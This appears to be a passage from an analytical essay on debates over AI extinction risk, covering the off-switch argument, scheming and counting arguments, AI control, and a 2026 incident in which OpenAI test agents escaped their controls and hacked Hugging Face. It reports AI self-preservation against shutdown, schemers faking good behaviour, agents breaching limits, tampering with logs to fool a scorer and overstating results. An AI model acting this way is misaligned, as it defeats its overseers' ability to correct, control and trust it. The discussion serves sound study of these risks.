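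But the term covers only what the engineers thought of. Zador suggested that a sufficiently powerful robot could put an impenetrable force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone. That plan harms nobody, so it avoids the penalty and is worth 1 again. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid. If engineers forbade force fields too, the robot might hide the switch or talk the human out of using it. Another participant, Richard Mallah, said that there were too many such caveats to add one by one, and that companies had commercial reasons to release AI before they had got it right.

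As a fallback, LeCun said the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once it had delivered the coffee. That holds for a single errand but not for a standing task such as making money on the stock market, the example that had started the thread. He also argued that instrumental goals are weak compared with built-in ones, since orangutans, which are not social animals, don't try to dominate each other. But orangutans still try to stay alive, and Russell's argument requires only that the robot do the same. Finally, LeCun thought people would always be able to change a machine's objective. They do this with children through upbringing and with companies through law, and engineers can rewrite a machine directly.

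This last reply is his best, but step 3 applies to it too. Replacing a system's objective makes it do worse by its present one, so it has a reason to resist the change. Bengio worried that an AI smarter than people might stop them from setting its goals. LeCun answered that people could build equally powerful AIs to set them, much as some training methods pair one network with a second that judges its output. Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that a network trained against a fixed judge settles on one kind of output that the judge accepts. LeCun also claimed that a machine built only to neutralise a rogue AI would always win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. He gave no other evidence for this, and the specialised machine would also need the right objective.

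Both sides then used Facebook as an example. LeCun, who worked there, said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a goal about two years earlier, so people do notice bad objectives and fix them. Russell said that the example supported his own argument, because able engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that billions of people used. Both were right, since the objective was wrong and people changed it. The risk of extinction depends on whether anyone could try again after the first serious mistake. Bengio thought that mistakes would do more harm as the systems became more powerful, and that people would have less time to react.

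He also suggested that LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem, while Russell was not. If so, much of their dispute was about how much risk was acceptable. LeCun described his position differently, saying that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell gave climate change as a counterexample, since nobody designed it.

The later *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* concluded that nobody had significantly changed their mind and that "confusion hangs thick in the air". Russell's proof covers one small decision problem. Other researchers have tried to prove similar results for AI agents in general, but Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the leading theorems face five challenges. The coffee robot therefore refutes the claim that power-seeking needs an evolved drive, but it doesn't establish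 how often trained AI systems will behave like the robot.

One of LeCun's points is now out of date. In 2019 he said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, and that nobody had a good design for a machine that could invent new strategies in the real world. Until someone did, he thought, the debate was like arguing about the sex of angels. That was a fair complaint then, but by 2026 AI companies were running large numbers of agents that do invent such strategies. His case now rests mainly on premise 3, the competence of the engineers.

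### Does the argument need wants?

Andreessen went further than LeCun in a 2023 essay, calling the fear of AI killing people a category error. He argued that a machine would have to want something before it could turn on its makers, and that software wants nothing because it is not alive.

The coffee robot is a problem for this argument too, because it presses the button without wanting coffee in any sense that involves feelings. Similarly, a chess program takes its opponent's queen without wanting to win. The extinction argument requires only a system that chooses actions based on their likely results and does this well in many different situations. Whether the system has experiences makes no difference to steps 2, 3 and 5. When people who warn of extinction write that an AI "wants" something, they can usually replace the word with a description of behaviour.

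In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope make an argument that is close to Andreessen's but better. They deny that an AI has a "true" goal hidden inside it. In their view, training gives it a large collection of habits for different situations, and people then describe some of those habits as pursuing a goal.

Belrose and Pope illustrate this with a hospital. Suppose a planning system uses a language model to generate many possible plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. They expect that, with enough plans to choose from, the system would pick a useless plan, such as having staff clean the room forever and never operate, rather than a scheme to prevent lawsuits, such as blackmailing the management into cancelling all surgery. The scoring program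 learned from ordinary hospital records, so the plans with extreme scores would be ones it scores wrongly.

This is a good objection to the idea that any powerful search under a simple objective must produce a cunning power-seeker. Even so, the patients still don't get their operations. The objection also depends on how AI companies build their systems. A company that trains agents to finish long tasks despite obstacles is rewarding the habits that make a system look goal-directed, and a system with persistent enough habits could be as hard to stop as a robot with one goal.

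### Does training work?

Belrose and Pope also have a positive case for optimism. Pope won a $50,000 first prize in September 2023 from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, for an essay against the scenario in which an AI suddenly becomes much more capable and departs from human values, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*. Later that year he and Belrose published "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. The argument is roughly this:

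1. Developers can read and alter every number inside an AI, decide everything it sees, and repeat an experiment as often as they like with its memory wiped.
2. Parents and teachers can do none of this to a child, yet most children grow up reasonably decent.
3. If an AI has a secret plan to do harm, training will tend to remove it, because the same circuits could be doing something useful for the task.
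4. Each generation of controllable AI can help people to control the next.
5. Therefore AI, even superhuman AI, will stay easier to control than people are.

Premise 3 depends on how gradient descent works. Developers use this procedure to train most modern AI. It measures how wrong an answer is, then slightly adjusts every number in the network to reduce the error. It reaches everything that affects the answer, including parts that no human understands. If some of the network's circuitry is used for a plot and doesn't improve the answers, training should therefore gradually remove the plot.

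Byrnes (2023) made two main objections in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. The first is that an easy solution helps only if everyone uses it. Some people will build an AI that pursues an outcome relentlessly, whether to win a war, make money or see what happens. Others may decide it is unethical to make only obedient machines. The 1% figure in "AI is easy to control" is for the whole risk of extinction, so it has to include the risk from these people.

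His second objection is that the essay is about language models. Byrnes expects the most powerful future AI to be more like a brain and to go on learning as it works. Such a system would have changed by the time an experiment ended, so the results might no longer apply to it. Human brains also don't get rid of unused plots very reliably, since someone can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it. Byrnes asked Belrose and Pope to disown their essay in advance for the case where powerful AI is trained in a meaningfully different way.

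Belrose refused, writing in a comment under Byrnes's post that the arguments hold for almost any AI whose circuits developers can adjust directly. Developers can include continued learning in their experiments, cut the AI's reasoning short, make it explain itself in words, or return it to an earlier state. These are real advantages that nobody has over a human employee. It is harder to say whether they are enough, because developers can have access to a system without understanding it. Byrnes gives the example of a language model that reliably answers "apple" where one might expect "banana". Everyone can look at the billions of numbers that produced the answer, but finding a satisfying explanation might still take decades.

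Belrose and Pope can correctly reply that gradient descent doesn't need an explanation to work. But it does need a score that rewards the right thing, and the most worrying objection is about that score. The AI researcher Sam Marks, commenting on the same post, agreed with much of the essay, including its claim that evolution is a misleading analogy for training. He was also very optimistic about AI that isn't much smarter than the smartest humans. He worried, however, that people might reward work that looks good to whoever marks it rather than work that is good. Training would then favour errors too subtle for them to spot, or interference with the measurements. Premise 3 doesn't answer this objection, because deception that raises the score is useful for the task, so gradient descent strengthens it.

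The other weak point is premise 4. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who later helped to investigate the Hugging Face incident, accepted there that the chain works if every generation reliably makes the next one share its aims. It may fail if people rely on monitoring, which is a weaker kind of control. He imagined AIs that behave well only until their tasks become too hard for humans to check. He thought a risk below 1% was too optimistic without more of a plan for superhuman models. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, a critique of the essay, adds that the most important test comes when an AI first has a real opportunity to act against people. People can simulate this beforehand, but the simulations depend on a theory of how the AI will behave, and if the theory is wrong, there may be no chance to retrain the AI.

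The essay seems right about the systems of 2023. Developers took models trained on most of the internet, including the worst of it, and turned them into mostly helpful assistants. That is evidence that training works when people can check the AI, but they may not be able to check the AI that the 1% figure is about.

### The counting argument

Some people who warn of extinction have a theoretical reason to expect training to fail. A "schemer" is an AI that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. In a report that Belrose and Pope quote, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed that an honest AI needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any goal, since almost any goal gives it a reason to score well. In this sense there are more possible schemers than honest systems, so, other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

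Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that AI can't learn anything. Researchers trained one network to add two four-digit numbers, showing it 992 of the 100 million possible sums. The number of ways to get those 992 right has some 430 million digits, and almost all of those ways give wrong answers on the other sums. The network learned to add, although someone who simply counted the ways would expect it to memorise its examples and fail on the rest. Other researchers showed that bad networks do exist by deliberately building some that were nearly perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training passed close to such networks but ended on one that was right 98.5% of the time.

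They argue that it is a mistake to treat every possibility as equally likely, because training strongly favors some outcomes over others. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising on its own is perhaps 0.1% or less.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes a related point with an old puzzle. If you draw a straight line across a circle at random, how likely is it to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? The answer is 1/3 if "random" means picking two points on the edge and joining them, 1/2 if it means picking a point along a radius and drawing the line through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if it means picking the line's midpoint anywhere in the circle. There is no correct answer until someone says how the line was drawn. Similarly, the share of "friendly" goals among all possible goals means little until someone describes how training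 selects goals.

The post's author still thinks counting arguments should carry some weight, but less the further they are from how developers actually train AI. In the comments, the author gives an example. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs. Yet clever animals with legs are common, because evolution selects for legs. Nobody knows whether training selects as strongly for AI that doesn't kill people.

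The best answer to Belrose and Pope comes from a commenter under their essay, who argues that the addition network is the wrong comparison because it can't know that it is in training. An AI that did know could have nearly any goal and still give the right answers, so its good behaviour would reveal little about which goal it had. The commenter grants that this may not be a good way to think about current language models. Another commenter describes an experiment that supports both sides. An agent learned to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level, and when researchers moved the coin, the agent ran to the right anyway. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training rounds fixed this, which is encouraging, but the researchers first had to know what had gone wrong.

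Counting alone shouldn't convince anyone that scheming is likely, but that doesn't mean the chance is 0.1%. Any estimate has to rest on the other evidence, which comes mostly from systems too weak to scheme well. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares for using an analogy with evolution to predict that AIs will have utterly alien preferences. The criticism is reasonable, and it also applies to LeCun, who uses evolution to reach the opposite conclusion.

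### Would people step in?

Suppose that an AI does end up with bad goals. Many anti-doomers think that people would stop it. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, asked: "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He assumed they would then turn the computers off. Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was not to build one. Swoboda and colleagues call this family of replies the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and reconstruct it as follows:

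1. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, events would have to pass several checkpoints. People would have to build it, hand over the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off.
2. At any checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
3. Therefore people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

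The argument shows only that catastrophe isn't inevitable. Few people who warn of extinction dispute this, and many of them are asking for an intervention. A preventable catastrophe can still happen, as wars do even though people could prevent most of them by making the right decisions. To show that catastrophe is unlikely, the argument also needs the premise that people will recognise a checkpoint when they reach it, and act.

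The checkpoints after the arrival of superintelligence are the weaker ones. In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Blake Richards and three co-authors argued that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would depend on people for energy and chips, as people depend on plants for oxygen. Swoboda and colleagues answer that it could earn money on financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, break into military networks, and store copies of itself in many places before anyone tried to switch it off. These abilities follow fairly directly from the definition of a superintelligence as something that far exceeds people at planning and persuasion. Anyone who remains unconvinced because they doubt such a thing can exist is disputing step 1. (The limits on AI's capability and speed are a separate matter.) Richards and his co-authors make a stronger point when they note that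 nobody has automated the economy yet. An AI's dependence on humans does give people more time, and it is a reason to watch how quickly that dependence shrinks.

Pinker's checkpoint, the decision whether to build the AI at all, is more promising. It requires people to recognise a dangerous AI before they finish it and then to cooperate in stopping. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people would do either. New models have shown abilities that their makers didn't predict, and tools for looking inside a model can give plausible but misleading explanations. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023, when much less money was at stake. Schmidt himself had become worried by then, though more about malicious use than superintelligence.

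### Are people the real danger?

Other critics think the trouble lies with people rather than machines. This is what Swoboda and colleagues call the Argument from Human Frailty. Frailty here includes ignorance, carelessness, greed and bias, in individuals and in organisations. A developer may neglect the quality of training data, a user may trust a system too much, and a regulator may favour an industry. Slightly shortened, the argument runs:

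1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. So people can reduce that risk by reducing the relevant frailties.
3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. Therefore there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

Premise 1 is either doubtful or uninformative. Researchers who work separately could each behave sensibly and still produce results that are dangerous when combined. A defender can say that combining results without enough care is also human frailty. But if every accident with technology counts as human frailty, premise 1 is true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

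The step to the conclusion is worse, because reducing the relevant frailties requires knowing which ones matter. An engineer might, for example, underestimate how an AI could get out of a test environment. Correcting that frailty means studying how AIs get out, which is the research that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues add that people may be unable to overcome their failings well enough, and that with a superintelligence they may get only one attempt. They also note that Hinton and LeCun assess the risk so differently that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong about it.

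The argument is still useful as a correction, because much of the danger from current AI does come from familiar human failings. Bengio worried about these in the 2019 thread, where he asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would act stupidly or greedily with a powerful AI. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the Checkpoints argument, which depends on people being alert and cooperative at the critical moment. An anti-doomer who uses both has to explain why people would be a reliable main safeguard if their carelessness is the main danger.

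### What happened at Hugging Face

This debate was fairly theoretical until July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models on hacking tasks, with some safeguards reduced and with controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past those controls and broke into parts of the company's own research systems, then into Hugging Face's, in an attempt to cheat on the test. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

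Two details in Mint's *When AI learns to cheat* (2026) help explain why. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 were practically impossible, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. In earlier training, an agent had found and used a hidden copy of the answer to a programming task, and the training procedure rewarded it because the answer was correct.

LeCun blames the "leaky" test environments and says the agents did exactly what people asked. He told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable" and that many AI labs lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. He has a good deal of support on this. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the incident the responsibility of OpenAI's management, and an OpenAI safety researcher also named poor security as a main reason why AI might do great harm. The agents were taking a hacking test, and nothing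 in the published accounts suggests that they planned to harm humanity or wished to survive.

OpenAI, by contrast, describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Greenblatt's (2026) *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* makes this hard to dismiss. It reports that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours and then spent days working out how to make the scoring program accept it, including attempts to tamper with logs. Nobody had asked them to do this, and if they had only been following instructions, they would have had no need to hide what they did from the scoring program.

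The two readings are partly compatible, because "what they were asked to do" has two meanings. The agents pursued a high score, which training had rewarded, but they did not do what OpenAI's staff meant by the test. That gap is a small-scale example of step 2 of the extinction argument. The incident is also a small-scale example of step 3, because the agents gained access to the internet and other people's computers to help their score, without any evolved drive to dominate. It doesn't follow that the later steps will come true as well. But LeCun's 2019 argument assumed that engineers would not be so incompetent as to leave out the safeguards, and in 2026 he said that engineers at one of the leading companies had done roughly that. His explanation of the incident, to the extent that it is convincing, therefore weakens his premise 3.

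The evidence for Belrose and Pope's view is mixed. The agents repeated behaviour that training had rewarded, as Belrose and Pope would expect, rather than pursuing a random alien goal, as a simple counting argument would suggest. But that behaviour was cheating, which the developers had reinforced without meaning to, much as Marks had feared. At least one agent declined to take part because it judged another agent's activity malicious, according to a passage from the investigators' report in the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. So training had produced some of the right behaviour, but not reliably.

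People did step in, which supports the Checkpoints argument, but they did so late. According to the timeline in Willison (2026), *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which AI model was behind it, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its own agents were responsible. The agents tried to cover their tracks but failed to change the final logs that human reviewers saw. Schmidt expected humans to notice, and in this case they did. It is unclear whether they would notice in time if the agents were more capable and had better reasons to hide. Schmidt's argument also took for granted that companies would be able to shut down or slow their models. Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the breach when they introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would require companies to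 keep that ability, as Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company* reports.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. The suggestion that it may be the last is speculation, but there is more support for calling it a warning shot, because it wasn't an isolated case. The research organisation METR had by then documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. We can't calculate a rate from this count, because nobody has published how many times agents behaved properly.

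The investigation also had limits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of three people who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The company asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI could also redact the report, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. The report is good evidence of how the agents behaved that week, but weaker evidence of how training led to that behavior. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models and examine the training data in future.

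## Is AI too limited or too slow to take over?

Anyone who rejects step 1 or step 4 of the extinction argument can skip most of the dispute about goals. Whether an AI would seek power matters less if nobody can build one far more capable than people, or if capability rises slowly enough for people to correct mistakes as they go. LeCun disputes step 1, at least for language models. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly dispute step 4, though they also doubt that "superintelligence" is a coherent idea.

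### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun accepts that machines will one day surpass people in every field, but he argues that language models won't, because they lack the kind of learned model of the physical world that lets a cat predict where it will land before it jumps. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a system that would learn largely from video. It would predict what happens next in abstract terms rather than pixel by pixel, and would use those predictions to test possible actions and plan.

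LeCun argues that most of what a child knows about the world can't have come from words. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, for a total of roughly 10¹⁵ bytes. That is about fifty times the text used to train the largest language models of the time. But the number of bytes is a poor measure of what anyone learns from them, since one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, and people blind from birth grow up no less intelligent. LeCun replies that the repetition is useful because it gives a learner patterns to find.

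His other argument is that errors accumulate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 0.1%, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000. The mathematics is right, but the conclusion depends on the errors being irretrievable. If a model notices and repairs 99% of its mistakes, the effective error rate falls to 0.001%, and a 10,000-token answer is correct about 90% of the time. Since 2024, developers have trained models to check and revise their work at length.

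### How did his predictions turn out?

Three of LeCun's predictions are specific enough to check:

- In January 2022, on Lex Fridman's podcast, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Language models were answering such questions correctly by early 2023.
- In March 2023, at a debate at New York University, he said that the build-up of errors could not be fixed without a major redesign. In November 2026 METR reported that public models could complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.
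- In January 2025, in Davos, he gave the current kind of language model three to five years before nobody in their right mind would use it as the central part of an AI system. That deadline runs from 2028 to 2030. Nearly two years in, the leading companies still build their systems around language models.

The first prediction was wrong. The second looks wrong too, though a defender could say that training models to check themselves and letting them use tools amounts to the redesign he asked for. If so, the redesign came quickly and was still based on the language model. The third is still open.

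This record suggests that he is a poor guide to what language models can do without understanding the physical world well, though it doesn't refute his view that they understand it badly. An AI that took over by hacking, persuasion and research might not need much of that understanding. Even if human-level AI does need a world model, AMI Labs is trying to build one, so step 1 would only come later.

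### Normal technology, stage by stage

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument survives fast progress better, because it hardly depends on what models can do. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute separates invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them) and diffusion. Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay split diffusion into early adoption and a longer period of adaptation, and give each stage its own measure and its own brakes:

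| Stage | Example from software | How to measure it | What slows it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | AI code editors | Trials with working professionals | Models can do things that they can't do reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves; safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

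The essay's best example of the gap between a method and a product is the software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tests partly measured its ability to repeat a doctor's diagnosis.

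Learning from experience is also slow where mistakes can do serious harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving produced better data, but it took two decades because they couldn't safely learn by crashing repeatedly. Much of the knowledge within a company is also unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each firm.

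Adaptation takes longest. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric motors and at first gained little. The gains came nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, once owners had rebuilt factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. The economist Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good comparison but gives equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which had no radical new technology behind it, and the information technology boom, which ended disappointingly early. Electrification alone is not enough to establish that the gains from AI will take forty years.

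In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor reduced the thesis to the causal claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when companies develop it, which leaves many chances to intervene in between. They added that people shouldn't adopt the thesis because a new model disappoints or abandon it because of a breakthrough. Their position is consistent, but it makes the thesis hard to test with any news about capabilities short of recursive self-improvement.

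They also don't expect AI's effects to stay small. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that AI would transform the economy, perhaps over a couple of decades, even if the models stopped improving, because people would gradually remove the barriers to using them. The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* interprets their view as predicting a gradual path to machines that can substitute for people in much of what they do, and argues that "normal" is the wrong word for that.

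### Power, control and resilience

The essay argues that intelligence is hard to define across species and that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, should be measured instead. People gained most of their power from tools and learning. A visitor from the ancient past would find modern people superintelligent, although human brains have changed little. AI is another such tool, so better AI also makes people more capable. The relevant contest is therefore between people who use AI and AI that acts alone.

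Narayanan and Kapoor think AI on its own will rarely outperform people by a wide margin, as it did in chess, because many tasks are more like predicting the weather, where there is a limit to how well anyone can do, and human experts have nearly reached that limit. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people with simple software at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

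They think people can keep control of AI without solving misalignment, and wrote in 2025 that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Many methods lie between sealing an AI in a box and having a human approve everything it does. Developers can audit a system before release, monitor it in use, and give it only the access its task requires. They also argue that a system which took commands too literally would fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

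The Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes four kinds of resilience measure: protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and legal capacity that defences need, taking steps that help however AI develops, and taking steps that make sense only if people stay in control.

A May 2026 sequel, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, explains why they prefer this to restricting who can have capable AI. Nuclear weapons limits work, to the extent they do, because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and openly available models trail the best ones by months. To keep capable AI scarce, a government would need to license models, restrict open ones and perhaps control the movement of researchers.

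Resilience has worked before in software security, where researchers have long had automatic tools that find flaws at a scale no human can match. The tools were free to everyone, and defenders used them to fix their own systems. To guard against biological weapons, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, whether or not the attacker used AI. The authors admit that this needs many agencies to work well together, which the US government is bad at. That is a serious weakness, since their plan relies mostly on resilience.

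### What the AI Futures Project disputes

The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, the forecast Alexander co-wrote. Its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes six claims: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits hold back its progress, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that control is enough without alignment, that policymakers can set "speculative" risks aside, and that nobody needs to prepare yet for distant ones.

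It criticizes Narayanan and Kapoor for judging the spread of AI by the most cautious users, when the boldest determine how fast it spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one study found 76% of doctors using ChatGPT for clinical decisions without waiting for their institutions. Another found that use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that such figures count access and occasional use. Surveys of doctors count transcribing dictated notes as use, and only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained its more capable "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day.

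Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about doctors, but doctors don't matter much to the extinction argument. The AI Futures Project says its scenario depends on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face few rules and have strong reasons to use their own latest models immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explicitly excludes military AI.

On whether AI is too slow, the AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in months. If self-driving cars took two decades, that shows how much data the AI of the time needed, and that need isn't fixed. A commenter under the project's post reasonably objects that people may learn quickly because evolution has given them most of the circuits they need, which developers can't simply copy into a machine.

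Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the outside world would still slow down a cleverer AI. New drugs need trials with thousands of patients over 10 to 15 years, however fast an AI proposes them. In the keynote, Narayanan therefore treated self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate achievements, none of which implies another. "Self-improvement" might mean only that a model tries many small changes to its own design and keeps those that work. He is right about the logic, but the AI Futures Project's argument requires only a likely causal link, and a system that could replace the world's AI researchers would surely make the other achievements more likely.

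His example also shows the limits of the argument. Clinical trials slow the search for a cancer cure because patients have to be safe, but an AI trying to seize control would have no reason to run one. In their May 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that human attackers can do harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. A misaligned AI that behaves like an attacker would not have to wait either. Slow diffusion is therefore a good reason to expect gradual economic change but a weak reason to expect safety. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate and that a reader can accept one without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson discussed their thesis in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), and by their account he accepts the economic argument but doubts the safety one.

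The dispute about superintelligence is partly about words. The AI Futures Project borrows from a joke paper which "proves" that no machine can be larger than a human, since size has no single definition. A long thin snake might be bigger or smaller than a person, but a jumbo jet is clearly bigger. The AI Futures Project also sees no reason why the limit on forecasting should be the present human level, given how much forecasters have improved since the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never tied the limit to human biology, and that it moves as data and training improve. They had argued that raw computation helps less in forecasting than in chess.

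They may well be right about forecasting elections, but the AI Futures Project's fallback argument doesn't depend on superhuman forecasting. It requires only AIs that are as able as the most brilliant people, run many times faster and can be copied at will. People using AI will outperform AI alone only as long as they contribute something, and in chess a human partner now adds little to a strong program.

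On control, the AI Futures Project quotes the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides all security threats into Mossad and not-Mossad. A good password stops ordinary criminals, but nothing on your computer will stop Israel's intelligence service if it is determined to get you. The group values control as a way to buy time while AI is roughly at human level, but doubts that monitoring would contain a superintelligence. Spy agencies face opponents of comparable skill, and they worry about whether their own agents are loyal.

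The Hugging Face attack is an awkward case for Narayanan and Kapoor. OpenAI's agents were nowhere near superintelligent, yet they got past OpenAI's controls. Narayanan and Kapoor locate the danger in deployment, so they have to explain how models still in evaluation broke into a real company. They could answer that tighter access and better monitoring would have prevented it, which is probably true, but that means one of the best-funded AI companies in the world failed at the kind of control that didn't seem hard.

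Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which had an estimated 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032 until astronomers took more measurements. They contrast it with nuclear war, where more observation would resolve little of the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war too. A quarter of them put the chance of one by 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. The project also notes that Narayanan and Kapoor take the erosion of social trust seriously without a precise model of it. Its best example is March 2020, when some commentators thought a COVID pandemic was too speculative to act on. The reply seems logically right to me, because not knowing whether a risk is zero doesn't justify treating it as zero.

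 Narayanan and Kapoor do want research into the question, so the practical dispute is over what to do before the results arrive.

On distant risks, Narayanan and Kapoor compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have planned for factories but not for computers. The AI Futures Project answers that earlier action on climate change and antibiotic resistance would have been cheaper. It also complains that the pair won't attach dates to their view. The pair reply that detailed scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. When asked about 2027, they said it would look much like 2025.

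### What happened by late 2026

Capabilities grew about as fast as the AI Futures Project expected. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR found that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. The tasks are mostly software tasks, and a 50% success rate is a low standard. If failures occur at a constant rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks of about 23 minutes. This fits Narayanan's report in July that two years of steep gains in accuracy had raised reliability by only five or ten percentage points.

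Narayanan's remarks on creativity have held up less well. He said in the same keynote that language models seemed "nowhere close" to the eureka moments of great science, though he acknowledged that this was a hypothesis. Two months later OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up a method of his, which OpenAI denies, so the solution is a disputed example of machine originality. A clearer example came in November, when the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old problem about the cheapest way to connect a network and wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Narayanan had also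 said that AI does best in fields where a computer can check the answer, and mathematics is the clearest example of such a field.

The evidence on self-improvement supports him more. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Narayanan's account of software work would predict something similar. He estimates that coding and debugging are perhaps a third of the job, and the rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If AI did that third instantly, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast.

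Epoch AI, a research group, tested the harder part of the work in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they hadn't seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

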